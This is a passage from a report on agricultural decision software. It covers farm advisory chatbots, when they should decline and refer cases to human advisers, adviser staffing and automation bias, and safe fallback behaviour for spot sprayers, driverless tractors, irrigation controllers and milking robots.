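Ali and colleagues connected their chatbot to soil sensors, which supply some facts that a farmer would otherwise have to measure. They tested it for 90 days at two sites in Pakistan's Punjab, with five participants, one of whom left midway. At each site, participants worked as usual for 15 days, had a dashboard of sensor readings for the next 15, and used the chatbot on WhatsApp for the last 15. They rarely opened the dashboard but used the chatbot almost daily. A few people found the chatbot convenient, but the pilot was too small and short to show any effect on yields.

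To test accuracy, the team wrote 99 artificial questions based on sensor data and had four language models judge the replies. The judges rated 92.9% of the answers to the hardest questions correct. On a separate measure of how closely answers followed the retrieved documents, medium-difficulty questions scored 87% but easy ones only 76.1%. Ali and colleagues think the easy questions were so vague that the search returned more generic material. Asking the farmer to be more specific might have helped.

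One exchange from the pilot shows why agronomists should also judge the replies. The probe gave a soil pH reading of 4.3 to 4.7, which is very acidic, in a plot of spinach. The chatbot suggested raising the pH with lime or neem oil. Lime raises pH, but neem oil only treats pests and diseases. The reading was also suspicious because soils in that region are mostly alkaline, and adding lime to alkaline soil would be a mistake. The worker, who could not afford the treatment, called the advice "solid and correct". Software following the six steps would have asked for a second soil test before recommending anything.

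In their AgriTune-R protocol, Li and colleagues propose that experts rate answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety and whether the answer admits uncertainty. One of the five test categories consists of requests that the model should refuse, and experts would not rate these answers for completeness. The protocol gives designers a sensible checklist, but Li and colleagues say they have not trained or tested a model, so it provides no evidence that following the checklist makes advice safer.

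### Whether caution drives farmers away

A chatbot that asks questions and sometimes declines to answer may lose users to one that always answers. Farmers in a hurry are the most likely to switch, and a general chatbot like Wu's is free and available on the same phone. If enough of them switch, the careful chatbot could increase total harm.

Some evidence supports this objection. In a survey of more than 800 farmers who used the AIEP services, the main reason for not recommending a service was that its information was incomplete or not relevant enough. Collis and colleagues report that all five services struggled to respond consistently within 5 seconds, and that typing or recording a question puts off many rural users, especially at first. At 5 to 8 seconds per reply, three extra questions add 15 to 24 seconds of silence to a phone call. However, the objection depends on what farmers do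 after a refusal, which none of these findings measure.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 farmers each ask 20 questions in a season, and that the software can't safely answer one of each farmer's questions. If it guesses, 30 farmers get seriously harmful advice. If it declines, some farmers leave for a careless chatbot, which makes the same guess. If 40 leave, 12 get seriously harmful advice, so declining still seems clearly better.

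But those 40 farmers also take their other 19 questions each to the careless chatbot. If it gives harmful answers to 3% of ordinary questions and the careful one to 1%, this adds about 15 harmful answers, bringing the total to 27. Declining is then only slightly better than guessing, and with these figures it becomes worse once more than 44% of the farmers leave. So the objection is strongest when software declines often and permanently loses farmers, and much weaker when it declines rarely, on questions where a mistake would destroy a crop.

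The designer can influence how many farmers leave. The software can answer the safe part of a question at once and ask only for details that would change the rest of the answer. It can offer buttons so the farmer doesn't have to type, and it can remember the replies. When a mistake would do little harm, such as in choosing between two suitable varieties to sow, it can state its assumption and answer without asking.

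A good question may also make the advice more useful. Among the surveyed farmers who had not acted on the advice they received, half said they couldn't get or afford what it called for. Asking what a farmer already has or can buy nearby would have prevented some of those useless answers.

Wu said that one cautious sentence would have stopped him, which also weakens the objection somewhat, but he said it after losing the crop, when it was easy to say. Researchers could settle the matter better with a trial. They could give some farmers a chatbot that asks questions and sometimes declines to answer, give others one that always answers, and record which products each group sprayed, including any chosen with another chatbot's help.

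## Passing a case to a person

When a chatbot declines to answer, the farmer needs someone who knows more than the software and can respond before the farmer has to act. A phone number alone doesn't guarantee this, so the designer has to plan referrals as carefully as defaults, including how many people are needed to handle them.

### When a referral helps

Passing a case to an adviser helps only if the adviser has information the software lacks. An agronomist looking at the same blurred photograph may do no better than the classifier, but one who heard last week that a neighbouring village has leaf curl virus will probably do better. The adviser also has to receive enough detail to judge the case, and reply while the farmer can still use the answer.

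Let D be the average cost to the farmer of following the default, X the average cost of following the adviser's answer, q the chance that the answer arrives in time, and R the cost of the adviser's time. A referral is worth making when

q × (D − X) > R

Suppose the default costs the farmer $60, the adviser's answer would cut this to $10, and the adviser's time costs $12. The answer saves $50 if it arrives in time, so asking is worthwhile only if the chance of that, q, is above 24%. A service that takes two days to reply is too slow when rain is due tomorrow, however good its advisers are.

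A farmer usually needs an answer well before the event that sets the deadline. If rain is due at 6 am, spraying takes three hours and it gets dark at 8 pm, the answer has to arrive by 5 pm the day before. The software should calculate the deadline for each case, because a standard 24-hour limit would be too long for this farmer and needlessly strict for someone choosing a seed variety.

Farmers can fill many gaps themselves, without an adviser. If 15% of questions name no crop, as in the *KrishokTech* test, a service with 10,000 questions a day gets 1,500 that farmers could complete by naming the crop.

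### What to hand over

A handover should let the adviser decide without interviewing the farmer again. For Wu's sesame question, it might have looked like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | His own messages in full, asking to clear weeds and insects from sesame by drone |
| Known facts | Sesame near Chuzhou, 10 July, spraying over the whole crop |
| Gaps | Which weeds he has, and how tall the sesame is |
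| Software's guesses | A grass herbicide may be suitable; no candidate for broadleaf weeds |
| Reason for referral | No evidence that sesame survives a broadleaf herbicide sprayed from above |
| Deadline | Before he sprays; the weeds can wait about a week |
| Advice given meanwhile | Do not spray; photograph the weeds |

The handover should include the farmer's own words, because the software may have misheard or mistranslated them. If he spoke, the handover should also include the recording. An adviser who knows Hindi would hear that he said "mushroom", not "mosquitoes".

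The referral should label each known fact as a measurement or an estimate and give the time of each reading. The reason for referral should be specific, since "low confidence" gives the adviser nothing to look up. The adviser also needs to see the interim advice, because the farmer may have followed it. For example, a farmer who followed advice to spray oil on his apple trees this morning can't safely use captan on them this week.

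The farmer's past cases can also help the adviser. Kisan Sarathi, an Indian government platform that connects farmers with agricultural scientists, gives its experts the farmer's history and earlier conversations, according to *The Kisan Sarathi Platform* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, PIB. Even if the adviser phones, the reply should also go back in writing, because a farmer can easily forget a dose. The features of India's national farmers' phone line include a text message with the gist of the advice, according to a parliamentary answer in India's Parliament Digital Library.

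### If nobody replies in time

When Mohan Yadav, the chief minister of Madhya Pradesh, launched a helpline for farmers, he called it and asked about a third crop to grow in summer. The Free Press Journal reports that the call centre took his name, told him it had registered his number, and said an officer would contact him. That reply may be acceptable for a question about next season. A farmer dealing with a spreading disease also needs to know when the call will come and what to do until then.

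Suppose an answer is due in four hours. If no adviser has opened the case after one hour, the software can offer it to a second adviser, and after two and a half it can phone a supervisor. If nobody has reviewed the case when the four hours are up, the software should tell the farmer so and say that the default applies. It must never treat silence from the adviser as approval of its guess.

The case should stay open, because a late answer may still improve the farmer's next decision. But the software has to check that the answer still applies before sending it on. For example, advice to spray this evening is bad advice if it arrives the next morning, when it is too windy to spray.

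Some cases shouldn't wait for a person. India's national farmers' helpline is open from 6 am to 10 pm, so a frost alarm at 2 am can't depend on it.

### How many advisers it takes

If a service receives 10,000 questions a day and refers 12.4% of them, the share that the first detector withheld in the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, it passes 1,240 cases a day to advisers. An adviser who spends 12 minutes on each case can handle 40 in eight hours, so the service needs 31 advisers on duty. If it runs seven days a week and each adviser works five, it has to employ 44, before allowing for holidays and illness.

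Thirty-one advisers can only just keep up with an average day. If 1,500 cases arrive in a day, 260 wait until the next day, and some will miss their deadlines.

Designers also have to choose the abstention threshold and the number of advisers together, because the best threshold depends on how many cases the advisers can answer. In the photograph example, a stricter detector withheld 28.6% of cases and still cost less overall, because each abstention cost only $15. Answering all the withheld cases would take 72 advisers. With 31, the service would leave 1,620 farmers a day without a reply, and the $15 figure would no longer apply to them.

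There are probably too few extension agents to take on this work. Collis and colleagues cite fewer than one agent per 750 farmers in India and one per 1,000 in Kenya, but the Indian source dates from 2019 and the Kenyan one from 2012. Digital Green's 2026 study, *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, reports more than 1,000 farmers per extension worker in many developing regions but gives no newer count for either country.

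If each farmer asks 20 questions in a 120-day season, 10,000 questions a day would come from 60,000 farmers. That many farmers would have at most 80 extension agents in India and about 60 in Kenya. Answering referrals would occupy 39% of the Indian agents and 52% of the Kenyan agents every day, leaving much less time for field visits.

### Ranking, grouping and reusing answers

Advisers can prevent more losses by not answering in order of arrival. Suppose that at 5:20 pm one adviser has these four cases, listed in the order they came in (the figures are illustrative):

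| Case | Advice given meanwhile | Answer needed by | Loss an adviser could prevent | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds in sesame | Do not spray | Friday | $300 | 20 |
| Choice of wheat variety | None | In two weeks | $50 | 5 |
| Wilting seedlings | Water and shade them | 6 pm today | $120 | 5 |
| Spots spreading on potatoes, rain tonight | Use the usual protectant | 6 pm today | $900 | 15 |

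If she handled the cases in order of arrival, she would finish the potato case at 6:05, five minutes late. She can meet every deadline by handling the potatoes first and the seedlings second.

The sesame case ranks low although a mistake could destroy the whole crop. The interim advice already protects the crop, so the adviser can only prevent the damage from a few more days of weeds. Ranking cases by their worst possible outcome would put every herbicide question at the top. A case like this ranks higher if the farmer seems likely to spray anyway.

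Similar cases can share an answer. If 30 growers in one valley send photographs of the same spots in the same week, an adviser can examine a few and write one reply. Bradshaw's message during the NEWA outage answered Vermont's apple growers together, since they had all lost the same forecast. If each grower had been referred separately, no extension service could have cleared the queue in time. The software should still check that each case meets the conditions of the shared answer, because a treatment that suits 29 of the growers may be illegal for one who harvests next week.

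Stored answers save work in later weeks. Digital Green found that about 20% of question types account for 70% of what farmers ask, which is why its experts review the common types first. The saving will probably be smaller for referred cases, because the software refers mostly what is unusual. With some cautious assumptions, the staffing might change like this:

| Assumption | Equivalent single cases a day | Advisers on duty |
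|---|---|---|
| Every case handled separately | 1,240 | 31 |
| 40% of cases come in groups of ten, and a group takes as long as two cases | 843 | 22 |
| Stored answers also settle a quarter of what remains | 632 | 16 |

Reusing stored answers also spreads mistakes, because one wrong dose reaches every farmer with a similar question. Each answer should therefore be stored with its crop, growth stage, place and method, the adviser's name and an expiry date. AIKosh, the Indian government's AI data portal, distributes a large collection of farmers' call-centre questions and advisers' replies under an open licence. The collection is useful for finding out what farmers ask, but the replies are a record of what advisers said on the phone, and a designer shouldn't load them into a chatbot without review.

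Average referral numbers also understate demand in the busy season. *Data-driven insights from farmer call center logs in India*, a progress report with preliminary results, finds that climate-related calls rise strongly with the monsoon and come mostly from certain states and districts. If referrals double in June, the service needs 62 advisers that month, or 32 with the grouping and reuse shown in the table.

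### India's farmer call centres

India has run a national phone line for farmers, originally called the Kisan Call Centre, since 2004. Agriculture graduates answer the calls, and mKisan's *Features of KCC* explains that they bring in a subject specialist by live conference call when they don't know the answer. *Kisan Call Centre*, a page from the agricultural university JNKVV, describes a third level that works offline and has to resolve whatever the specialists could not.

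The Ministry of Agriculture's *Implementation of Escalation Process* (October 2014) set out a revised path for difficult questions, from block to district to state. The new process sensibly sent questions from blocks without an internet connection straight to the district, and it let senior officers follow a question's progress and have wrong answers corrected.

Eight months later, a reporter found that the path was rarely used (Business Standard, *How Kisan Call Centres work*). Staff at state centres said they had mostly stopped passing on farmers' questions because state officers didn't want to be disturbed. At a research institute in Delhi, three specialists turned down the server between one and two every afternoon to eat lunch in peace. They also got more calls about matters such as bank loans, compensation and the next earthquake than about farming.

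The line took about 14,000 calls a day at the time. INFLIBNET's *Kisan Call Centre*, an undated teaching text, reports more than 200 graduates at the first level and 150 specialists at the second. If those numbers held in 2015 and the graduates had referred 12.4% of calls, each specialist would have had about 12 cases a day. So the problem was probably not a shortage of specialists. It seems more likely that answering referrals was nobody's main job. A service that relies on outside experts should pay for their time, name who is on duty each hour and publish how many referrals they answer before the deadline.

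Filtering out off-topic questions would have helped the specialists in Delhi. In the *KrishokTech* test, an intent classifier rejected 25 of 30 off-topic questions. The other five were about the weather, a topic the system is designed to accept.

Official statistics for the line include little about referrals. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare told parliament in *Kisan Call Centre* (2022) that the centres answered 95% of calls on average, but a call counts as answered when somebody picks it up, even if the farmer hangs up with no solution. In 2026 the government renamed the line the Kisan Helpline Centre. *New Kisan Helpline Centre Launched for Farmers in Tripura, Mizoram, Meghalaya* (2026) describes a better rule for complaints, which would also benefit crop referrals. After an official resolves a complaint, it goes back to the centre, which asks the farmer for feedback before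 closing it.

Ama Krushi, a service for farmers in the state of Odisha, answered recorded questions within 48 hours, according to a tender for a company to run it (OCAC, 2021). Farmers could also speak to an agent, who forwarded hard questions to specialists. The service took about 50,000 calls a month, of which 10–15% (5,000 to 7,500) were questions. OCAC, the state's computing agency, planned for 102 call-centre staff and 20 specialists as the service grew to 3.5 million farmers.

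At the 2021 volume, the specialists would have had at most 17 questions each per working day, even if they had answered every one themselves. They also had to write the weekly advice for all farmers, and enrolment has since grown far beyond the plan. *Ama Krushi*, by PxD, the non-profit that built the service, reports close to 7.9 million farmers enrolled in what is now called the Krushi Samruddhi Helpline. The 48 hours is the service's own description, not a measured result. A reply in that time would be quick enough for a question about next month's fertiliser but too slow for most spraying decisions.

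Kisan Sarathi is nominally larger, with 4,767 scientists and 29.5 million registered farmers. But by June 2026, almost five years after its launch, it had handled 1.92 million queries, or about 1,070 a day. The 1,240 referrals in the staffing example would exceed this national platform's daily average.

India's government chatbots handle many more queries. The largest, Kisan e-Mitra, handles over 8,000 a day, according to PIB, but TelecomTalk's *PM-KISAN Scheme Disburses Rs 4.27 Lakh Crore; AI Chatbot Boosts Farmer Outreach* describes them as questions about eligibility and payments under a farm income scheme. Software can look up those answers in a database, but it can't look up what caused the spots on a particular leaf. Bharat-VISTAAR, a newer government assistant, does give crop advice. Tech Observer reports that the government intends to connect it with the extension networks that work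 in villages, which suggests that it doesn't yet pass cases to people.

Another approach is to give the AI to the advisers. Wadhwani AI, a non-profit, has built a chatbot that finds weather information for call-centre staff, and says it has resolved over 279,000 queries. If a tool like this cut the time per referral from 12 minutes to 9, the example would need 24 advisers instead of 31.

### Plant samples and stopped tractors

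A photograph of yellow leaves can't show whether the cause is a virus, rotting roots or last year's herbicide, so some cases need a physical specimen. A trained adviser at a plant clinic can examine a specimen the farmer brings in, and a diagnostic laboratory can test it for a particular disease. The software can explain what to collect, usually a whole plant with its roots and some tissue that is still alive. If the post takes two days and the test three, the interim advice has to cover five days and should include separating the affected plants or avoiding work in that part of the field.

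Under the ministry's 2014 process, a farmer could take a specimen to a Common Service Centre, a local shop for online services, where the operator photographed it and entered the question into the same system. The operator could charge 5 rupees for answering the question himself. If he passed it on, he could charge 3 rupees, and 2 more for delivering the expert's reply. He earned the same either way, though sooner if he answered. Paying him only for answers would have given him a reason to guess instead of passing the question on.

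Remote staff can also review images from a driverless tractor that has stopped because its software couldn't identify something ahead. They have minutes rather than days to respond, so they need spare capacity. Suppose 200 tractors each stop twice an hour and a review takes 30 seconds on average. That is 3.3 hours of work every hour, which four reviewers could just manage. But if stops come at random and review times vary, the average wait would be about 30 seconds. A fifth reviewer would cut it to about 6 seconds.

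Low sun or dust could stop many of the tractors at once, and then even five reviewers would fall behind. Each tractor has to stay stopped until someone replies. The reviewer needs a live view, because a child who was outside the picture a minute ago may now be in front of the wheels.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

An adviser who accepts the software's guess gives it more authority without making it more accurate, and referred cases contain an unusually high share of wrong guesses. In the photograph example, the guess was wrong for all 79 unfamiliar cases among the 124 withheld. At 1,240 withheld cases a day, there would be 790 wrong guesses on unfamiliar cases. If advisers accepted one in ten of these, 79 farmers a day would receive a wrong answer endorsed by an expert.

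Most of the evidence on whether people catch such errors comes from outside farming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An adviser's screen should therefore make rejecting a guess as easy as accepting it, and shouldn't fill in the reply in advance.

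Experts do better in some respects. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) studied 18 clinicians labelling data with automatic recommendations. They remained suitably sceptical of the recommendations but took less initiative. An agronomist who behaved the same way might correct a wrong disease name among a system's suggestions but never consider that herbicide drift, which the system hadn't suggested, had caused the damage.

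In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' judgements, the AI's prediction influenced the final answer more under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on it less, but according to the paper they may also ignore good advice. If farm advisers react similarly, raising each adviser's quota from 40 to 60 cases a day would reduce the number of advisers needed by ten but also let more of the software's errors through.

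One remedy for over-reliance is to have the adviser record a diagnosis before seeing the software's. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites a proposal of this kind. It also cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, so adding the software's reasoning to the handover may not help. If recording a diagnosis first adds two minutes to each case, the service needs 37 advisers instead of 31, so this step may be worth reserving for cases where a mistake would be permanent.

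The closest farm example is Digital Green's review of chatbot answers, though it was meant to produce reliable training data, not to measure deference. Four experts scored and corrected the answers, and a second reviewer independently scored 20% of them. A senior agronomist settled any disagreement of more than one point on a five-point scale. Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses.

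That suggests the reviewers were consistent, but both started from the same chatbot answer and could have overlooked the same error. Another 10% of the queue were answers that reviewers had already scored, which shows whether their standards drift. A referral service could adapt this by adding old cases with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong guess, and counting how often its advisers accept the guess.

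## Fallback in machines that spray, drive, irrigate and milk

A machine in the middle of a job often needs a fallback that starts within seconds, before any adviser could reply. The right fallback depends on the machine. When its sensors fail, a weed sprayer should usually spray more, and a driverless tractor should usually stop. An irrigation controller should keep watering on a simpler schedule, and a milking robot should keep milking but discard the milk.

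| Machine | Trigger | Fallback | Signal to the operator | Way back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot sprayer | Dirty camera; boom too high, too low or too fast | Open every nozzle on that part of the boom, or close them all | Alert in the cab | Clean the camera, slow down or level the boom |
| Driverless tractor | Unknown obstacle; position lost | Stop the wheels and the implement | Alert and live pictures to a supervisor | Supervisor confirms that the whole area is clear |
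| Irrigation controller | Weather or soil signal lost | Water to a stored schedule, with a time limit | Alert on the controller and phone | Fresh readings pass the fault checks |
| Milking robot | Cow not identified; milk suspect; sensor silent | Milk the cow and keep the milk out of the tank | Alert with the cow's number | Someone checks the cow, her records and her milk |

If the designer leaves out the last column, the machine may stay in fallback all day or return to normal too soon.

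### What puts See & Spray into fallback

John Deere's See & Spray uses cameras on the boom to find weeds and opens only the nozzles needed to hit them. The Select version sprays any green plant on bare ground, and the Premium and Ultimate versions distinguish weeds from a growing crop. Koenig Equipment's *John Deere See & Spray*, a dealer's setup guide, lists two settings for fallback mode: Off, which stops spraying, and Broadcast, which sprays continuously. The guide generally recommends Broadcast, as does LandMark, another dealer, whose February 2025 checklist puts killing weeds ahead of saving chemical.

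LandMark gives four causes of fallback: boom height, nozzle speed, camera health and a nozzle moving in reverse. It recommends keeping the boom between 26 and 47 inches above the ground and gives 12 and 55 inches as the limits near which fallback starts. Sprayers101's *John Deere See & Spray Select* reports that fallback on the Select version starts when the boom leaves the 26-to-47-inch range, so a farmer needs the figures for his own model. The difference matters on rough ground. John Deere's *See & Spray Gen 2* claims that the company's height control keeps the boom tip within 10 inches of its target 95% of the time. With a target of 28 inches, which LandMark recommends for an 8-inch crop, a 10-inch dip takes the tip to 18 inches, well below the recommended range but still above the 12-inch limit.

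The speed limit applies to the nozzles, and in a turn the outer nozzles move faster than the sprayer. If v is the sprayer's speed, R the radius of the turn and w half the boom's width, the outer tip moves at

v × (1 + w / R)

On a 120-foot boom, w is 60 feet. If the sprayer takes a turn with a 300-foot radius at 10 mph, its outer tip moves at 12 mph, the limit for Premium machines. The inner tip moves at v × (1 − w / R), so it travels backwards in any turn with a radius of less than 60 feet, which would explain the fourth cause on LandMark's list.

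The boom can also swing forward on a straight run and briefly exceed the speed limit. According to Sprayers101's *Nozzle Selection for See & Spray Select Spot Sprayers*, fallback typically turns on all the nozzles in the affected region of the boom, so operators drive below the limit to avoid wasting chemical.

The operator can check for faults on the status page, which shows a green mark for each working camera and processor, and in the diagnostics menu, which keeps a history of fallbacks. AgWeb's *See & Spray* also mentions an alert in the cab when dirt or dust blocks a camera. The operator can correct a speed or height problem by slowing down or levelling the boom, but has to stop and wipe a dirty camera.

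Some conditions make the system miss weeds without triggering fallback. Ultimate machines enter fallback at 15 mph, but LandMark warns that they can miss weeds above 12 mph when they cross the rows at an angle. The crop can also block the cameras' view of weeds if the angle is too steep or the plants are too tall. LandMark tells operators never to cross soybean rows at more than 30 degrees, and to consider switching manually to broadcast spraying if the crop is too large. The operator gets no warning of these failures, because the cameras are clean, the speed is below the fallback threshold and the display is green. A designer could catch some of them by comparing the sprayer's heading with the planting lines and lowering the speed limit when it crosses the rows.

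### The 2026 changes to reduce dust

In January 2026 Deere announced See & Spray Gen 2, for sprayers of model year 2027. Miller reports in *John Deere Rolls Out Upgrades for See & Spray and Tillage* that the company moved the four centre cameras from the back of the sprayer to the front because the tyres had been throwing dust at them. Owners can retrofit the change to sprayers as old as model year 2018. *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* (2026) quotes a Deere manager who said the cameras had trouble in soft, sandy fields.

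This should prevent some fallbacks, but it affects only four of the 36 cameras. Neither report gives a measured reduction in blockages, so a farmer with sandy fields should compare the fallback history before and after the upgrade.

The new design also has three processors, down from as many as ten. If the cameras are divided evenly, each processor now handles 12, and one failure could put a third of the boom into fallback, compared with about a tenth with ten processors. A buyer should ask whether the remaining processors can take over.

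Another new feature lets the operator vary the sprayer's dose with the amount of living plant material, and choose either no spray or the maximum rate where there is little of it. If the software counted a blocked camera as "no plants", the strip would get no spray or the maximum rate, depending on that choice. The software therefore needs a separate setting for missing readings.

### The cost of falling back to full spraying

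Precision Farming Dealer's *What Farmers Are Saying About See and Spray Technology* quotes a farmer who saved about 60% of his spray. Suppose another farmer expects the same saving, but a fifth of his field falls back to Broadcast. If s is the saving where targeting works and f is the share of the field in fallback, the overall saving is

s × (1 − f) = 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%

The farmer still saves nearly half his herbicide, but the tank empties early. Targeted spraying uses an average of 6 gallons an acre instead of the full 15, so a 1,200-gallon tank should cover 200 acres. If the sprayer falls back to the full rate on a fifth of the field, the average rises to 7.8 gallons and the tank covers about 154 acres. The farmer has to mix another 360 gallons to finish, perhaps as the wind picks up.

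An estimate of how many more acres a tank will cover should therefore use the actual flow, including fallback, rather than the planned saving. The 2027 sprayers estimate the time until the tank is empty and alert crews to help them plan refills, according to the *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest*.

With fallback set to Off, the sprayer would use only 960 gallons, but 40 acres would get no herbicide. Unless the sprayer maps those acres, the farmer may not find them until the weeds are too big to kill easily. Under the cost rule for choosing a default, Broadcast is the better setting in most fields because a few extra gallons cost less than a second pass and the lost yield.

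### A reduced dose everywhere

WEEDit, a competing system, has a combined mode in which the whole boom continuously sprays a fraction of the full dose, and nozzles give the full dose where a sensor detects a plant. Deere's A & B mode does much the same with two sets of nozzles.

Sprayers101 gives an example with a tank mixed for 10 gallons an acre. The front nozzles spray 3 gallons an acre over the whole field, which is enough to control weeds that have just emerged, and the rear nozzles add 7 gallons an acre on larger weeds. If the rear nozzles treat 40% of the field, the average is 3 + 0.4 × 7, or 5.8 gallons an acre. That saves 42%, compared with 60% if the sprayer applied the full 10 gallons to that 40% and nothing elsewhere.

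In return, the farmer gets some protection against faults that the software doesn't detect and that therefore trigger no fallback. The background dose also reaches seedlings too small for a working camera to pick out. It gives only weak protection against missed large weeds, however, because 30% of the dose may injure a weed without killing it, and repeated low doses can select for resistant weeds. Combined mode therefore still needs a fallback for failed sensors.

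Rometron's *WEED-IT Quadro User Manual* (2020) explains that WEEDit's sensors respond to the fluorescence of chlorophyll in living leaves and work in any light. Deere's original Select cameras need daylight, and the company recommended against using them within 30 minutes of dawn or dusk. Each WEEDit sensor covers one metre of the boom, so a dead one leaves a narrow strip that is easy to overlook from the cab. The system tests itself at start-up and displays warnings and errors on the control unit.

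### When full spraying is the wrong default

Neither dealer's guide gives an example of when to choose Off, but there are several.

Opening every nozzle is most clearly a bad fallback when the crop can't survive the product. A farmer might use targeted spraying to put a harsh herbicide on scattered weeds and accept the loss of the few crop plants beside them. If the sprayer then opened every nozzle in a section because its camera was dusty, he would lose a whole strip of crop. Opening every nozzle is also a bad fallback if the label allows only spot treatment, or if a full dose would exceed the season's limit for the field.

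If the law or the product label forbids spraying within 10 metres of a stream, the map of that no-spray strip has to override the fallback setting. The sprayer needs a reliable position to apply the map. If the position signal fails near the stream, the nozzles should close, because they may be over the strip. Further away, they can safely keep spraying for a distance that depends on how fast the position error grows.

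The setting should therefore be specific to the product and the field, and the software should prompt the farmer to choose it again when either changes. A farmer who chooses Broadcast for a soybean field in the morning may forget to change it before spraying beside a neighbour's organic vegetables that afternoon. On a sprayer with two tanks, each tank needs its own setting. Deere's dual-tank option can broadcast a fungicide while it spot-sprays a herbicide, and a camera fault is no reason to stop the fungicide.

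According to Koenig Equipment, the system displays a message and switches to Broadcast-only mode if a nozzle tip is unsupported. A farmer who chose Off to protect a crop should check that the mode change can't override that setting.

### Stopping a driverless tractor

A driverless tractor should stop when its software can't identify something ahead. Most farmland is unfenced. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, notes in its position paper *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) that the danger zones around these machines are generally open to the public. It wants reliable detection of everyone who might be there, including children, and considers current driver-assistance systems inadequate for this.

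The tractor needs to detect a person from further away than its stopping distance, which is

v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 12 km/h (3.3 m/s), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the distance is 4.4 metres. On a wet slope with a heavy implement, the deceleration might be only 1 m/s², and the distance grows to 7.2 metres. If the cameras can reliably detect a child lying in the crop only from 6 metres, the tractor is safe on dry ground and dangerous on wet. Halving the speed cuts the wet distance to 2.2 metres. Slowing down is thus a useful first step when dust or low sun shortens the view, with a full stop if the view gets worse.

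If a tractor loses its satellite signal, it can continue for a short time by estimating its position from its heading and the rotation of its wheels. Suppose this estimate drifts by 2% of the distance travelled, and the tractor may stray by no more than half a metre. It can then travel 25 metres, which takes 7.5 seconds at 12 km/h. If the signal hasn't returned by then, the tractor should stop.

Stopping can be dangerous. A tractor that halts on a track between two fields may block a road or be hit by another machine. On a steep bank it may slide. In dry stubble, its hot exhaust can start a fire. A sprayer that stops with its nozzles open will soak one patch of ground. The designer therefore has to specify the stop in detail. A tractor with a powered implement might close the nozzles, cut the drive to the implement, stop the wheels, apply a brake that holds without power, and turn on the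 warning lights.

The best solution is to keep a tractor from stopping where it would be a hazard. Before the tractor crosses a track, for instance, its software can check that the position signal is good and the far side is clear, and keep it in the field if either check fails. Driving on to a safer place after a fault is reasonable only if the sensors needed for that move still work. A tractor that has stopped because it can't identify an obstacle shouldn't try to drive around it.

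The implement complicates fallback because it may be wider than the tractor and hide people behind it. KAN wants the tractor's safety system to recognise the implement, monitor it if necessary and prevent the tractor from moving off if the combination is unsafe. Deere's autonomy-ready ripper, which loosens deep soil, is mostly unchanged apart from some wiring and a mast for a satellite receiver, according to Miller. The receiver can supply the tool's position but can't detect a person standing beside the tool.

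After a driverless tractor stops, the remote reviewer has to check its sides and rear as well as the object that caused the stop. If the picture doesn't cover the whole danger zone, somebody has to walk out to the tractor. Frequent visits cause delays and also reduce the tractor's safety advantage, since KAN attributes at least half the accidents on manually operated farm machines to climbing on and off.

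### Irrigation controllers and stuck valves

A lost signal is less urgent for an irrigation controller than for a tractor, since a crop in deep soil can usually last a day or two on the water already there. The danger is that the loss goes unnoticed for weeks.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's WaterSense programme, which labels water-saving products, has a specification for weather-based irrigation controllers. A controller must indicate when it isn't receiving a weather signal and is no longer adjusting the watering to current conditions. It must also be able to fall back on historical weather data or on a percentage of a set schedule, and it must keep its settings through a power cut without an external battery. The specification covers lawns and gardens, so meeting it doesn't prove that a product suits a farm, but a farm buyer can reasonably ask for the same features.

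A historical irrigation schedule is a good fallback in ordinary weather, but it provides too little water in a heatwave. Like any other substitute for current data, it needs a time limit, after which someone checks the soil.

Many soil-moisture controllers run a fixed timetable and interrupt it when the soil is wet enough. If the sensor's wire breaks, the electronics may read the soil as permanently wet and block every watering, or as permanently dry and allow them all. Designers should have the controller treat a broken wire as a separate signal from wet or dry soil. For an established crop, it can then run the timetable at a reduced rate and send an alert.

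These fallbacks depend on the valve working correctly. A common type of electric valve closes when the power fails. Battery-powered controllers often use latching valves, which need a brief pulse of current to open and another to close. If the battery dies while a latching valve is open, the valve stays open. Grit under the seal can also hold either type open after the controller has sent the command to close.

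Suppose a valve on one hectare applies 2 mm an hour and should close after three and a half hours, when the crop has had 7 mm. If it sticks open and runs for 12 hours in total before anyone notices, the field gets 24 mm. The extra 17 mm is 170 cubic metres of water, and much of it may drain away with the fertiliser.

Water should stop flowing soon after an irrigation controller closes the last valve, and a flow meter can detect when it doesn't. The controller can then shut a master valve upstream or stop the pump. An independent timer should also limit the running time, in case the controller has crashed. If the system injects fertiliser into the water, the injector has to stop whenever the flow stops.

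Shutting the master valve cuts off water to every block, including any seedling trays, so the alert has to reach someone who can come the same day. Until then, the controller could open the master valve briefly to water the seedlings, though this would waste some water in the block with the stuck valve.

When sprinklers are protecting a crop from frost, their valves should stay open if the controller loses its signal, which reverses the usual default. Some growers run sprinklers through a freezing night because water releases heat as it turns to ice on the buds. If the sprinklers stop before the air warms up, evaporation can cool the wet buds and cause more damage than not sprinkling at all. The pump therefore also needs a backup power supply.

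### Milking robots and suspect milk

A milking robot can't simply stop when a sensor fails, because the cow in the stall still needs milking. It can milk her and divert the milk to a separate container or the drain.

The US Pasteurized Milk Ordinance, the model code behind Grade A milk rules, requires farmers to keep abnormal milk out of the supply by milking affected cows last or with separate equipment and discarding their milk. The same applies to cows treated with drugs that could pass into the milk and harm people. In a robot barn the cows choose when to be milked, so farmers cannot make sure a sick one is milked last. The robot has to identify her, divert her milk and clean the shared parts before the next cow.

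Identifying the cow is therefore as important as testing her milk. A sensor that measures the milk's electrical conductivity may detect an infected udder, but it won't detect an antibiotic that the farmer gave yesterday. For that, the software needs the cow's identity and an up-to-date treatment record. If either is missing, the software should divert the milk.

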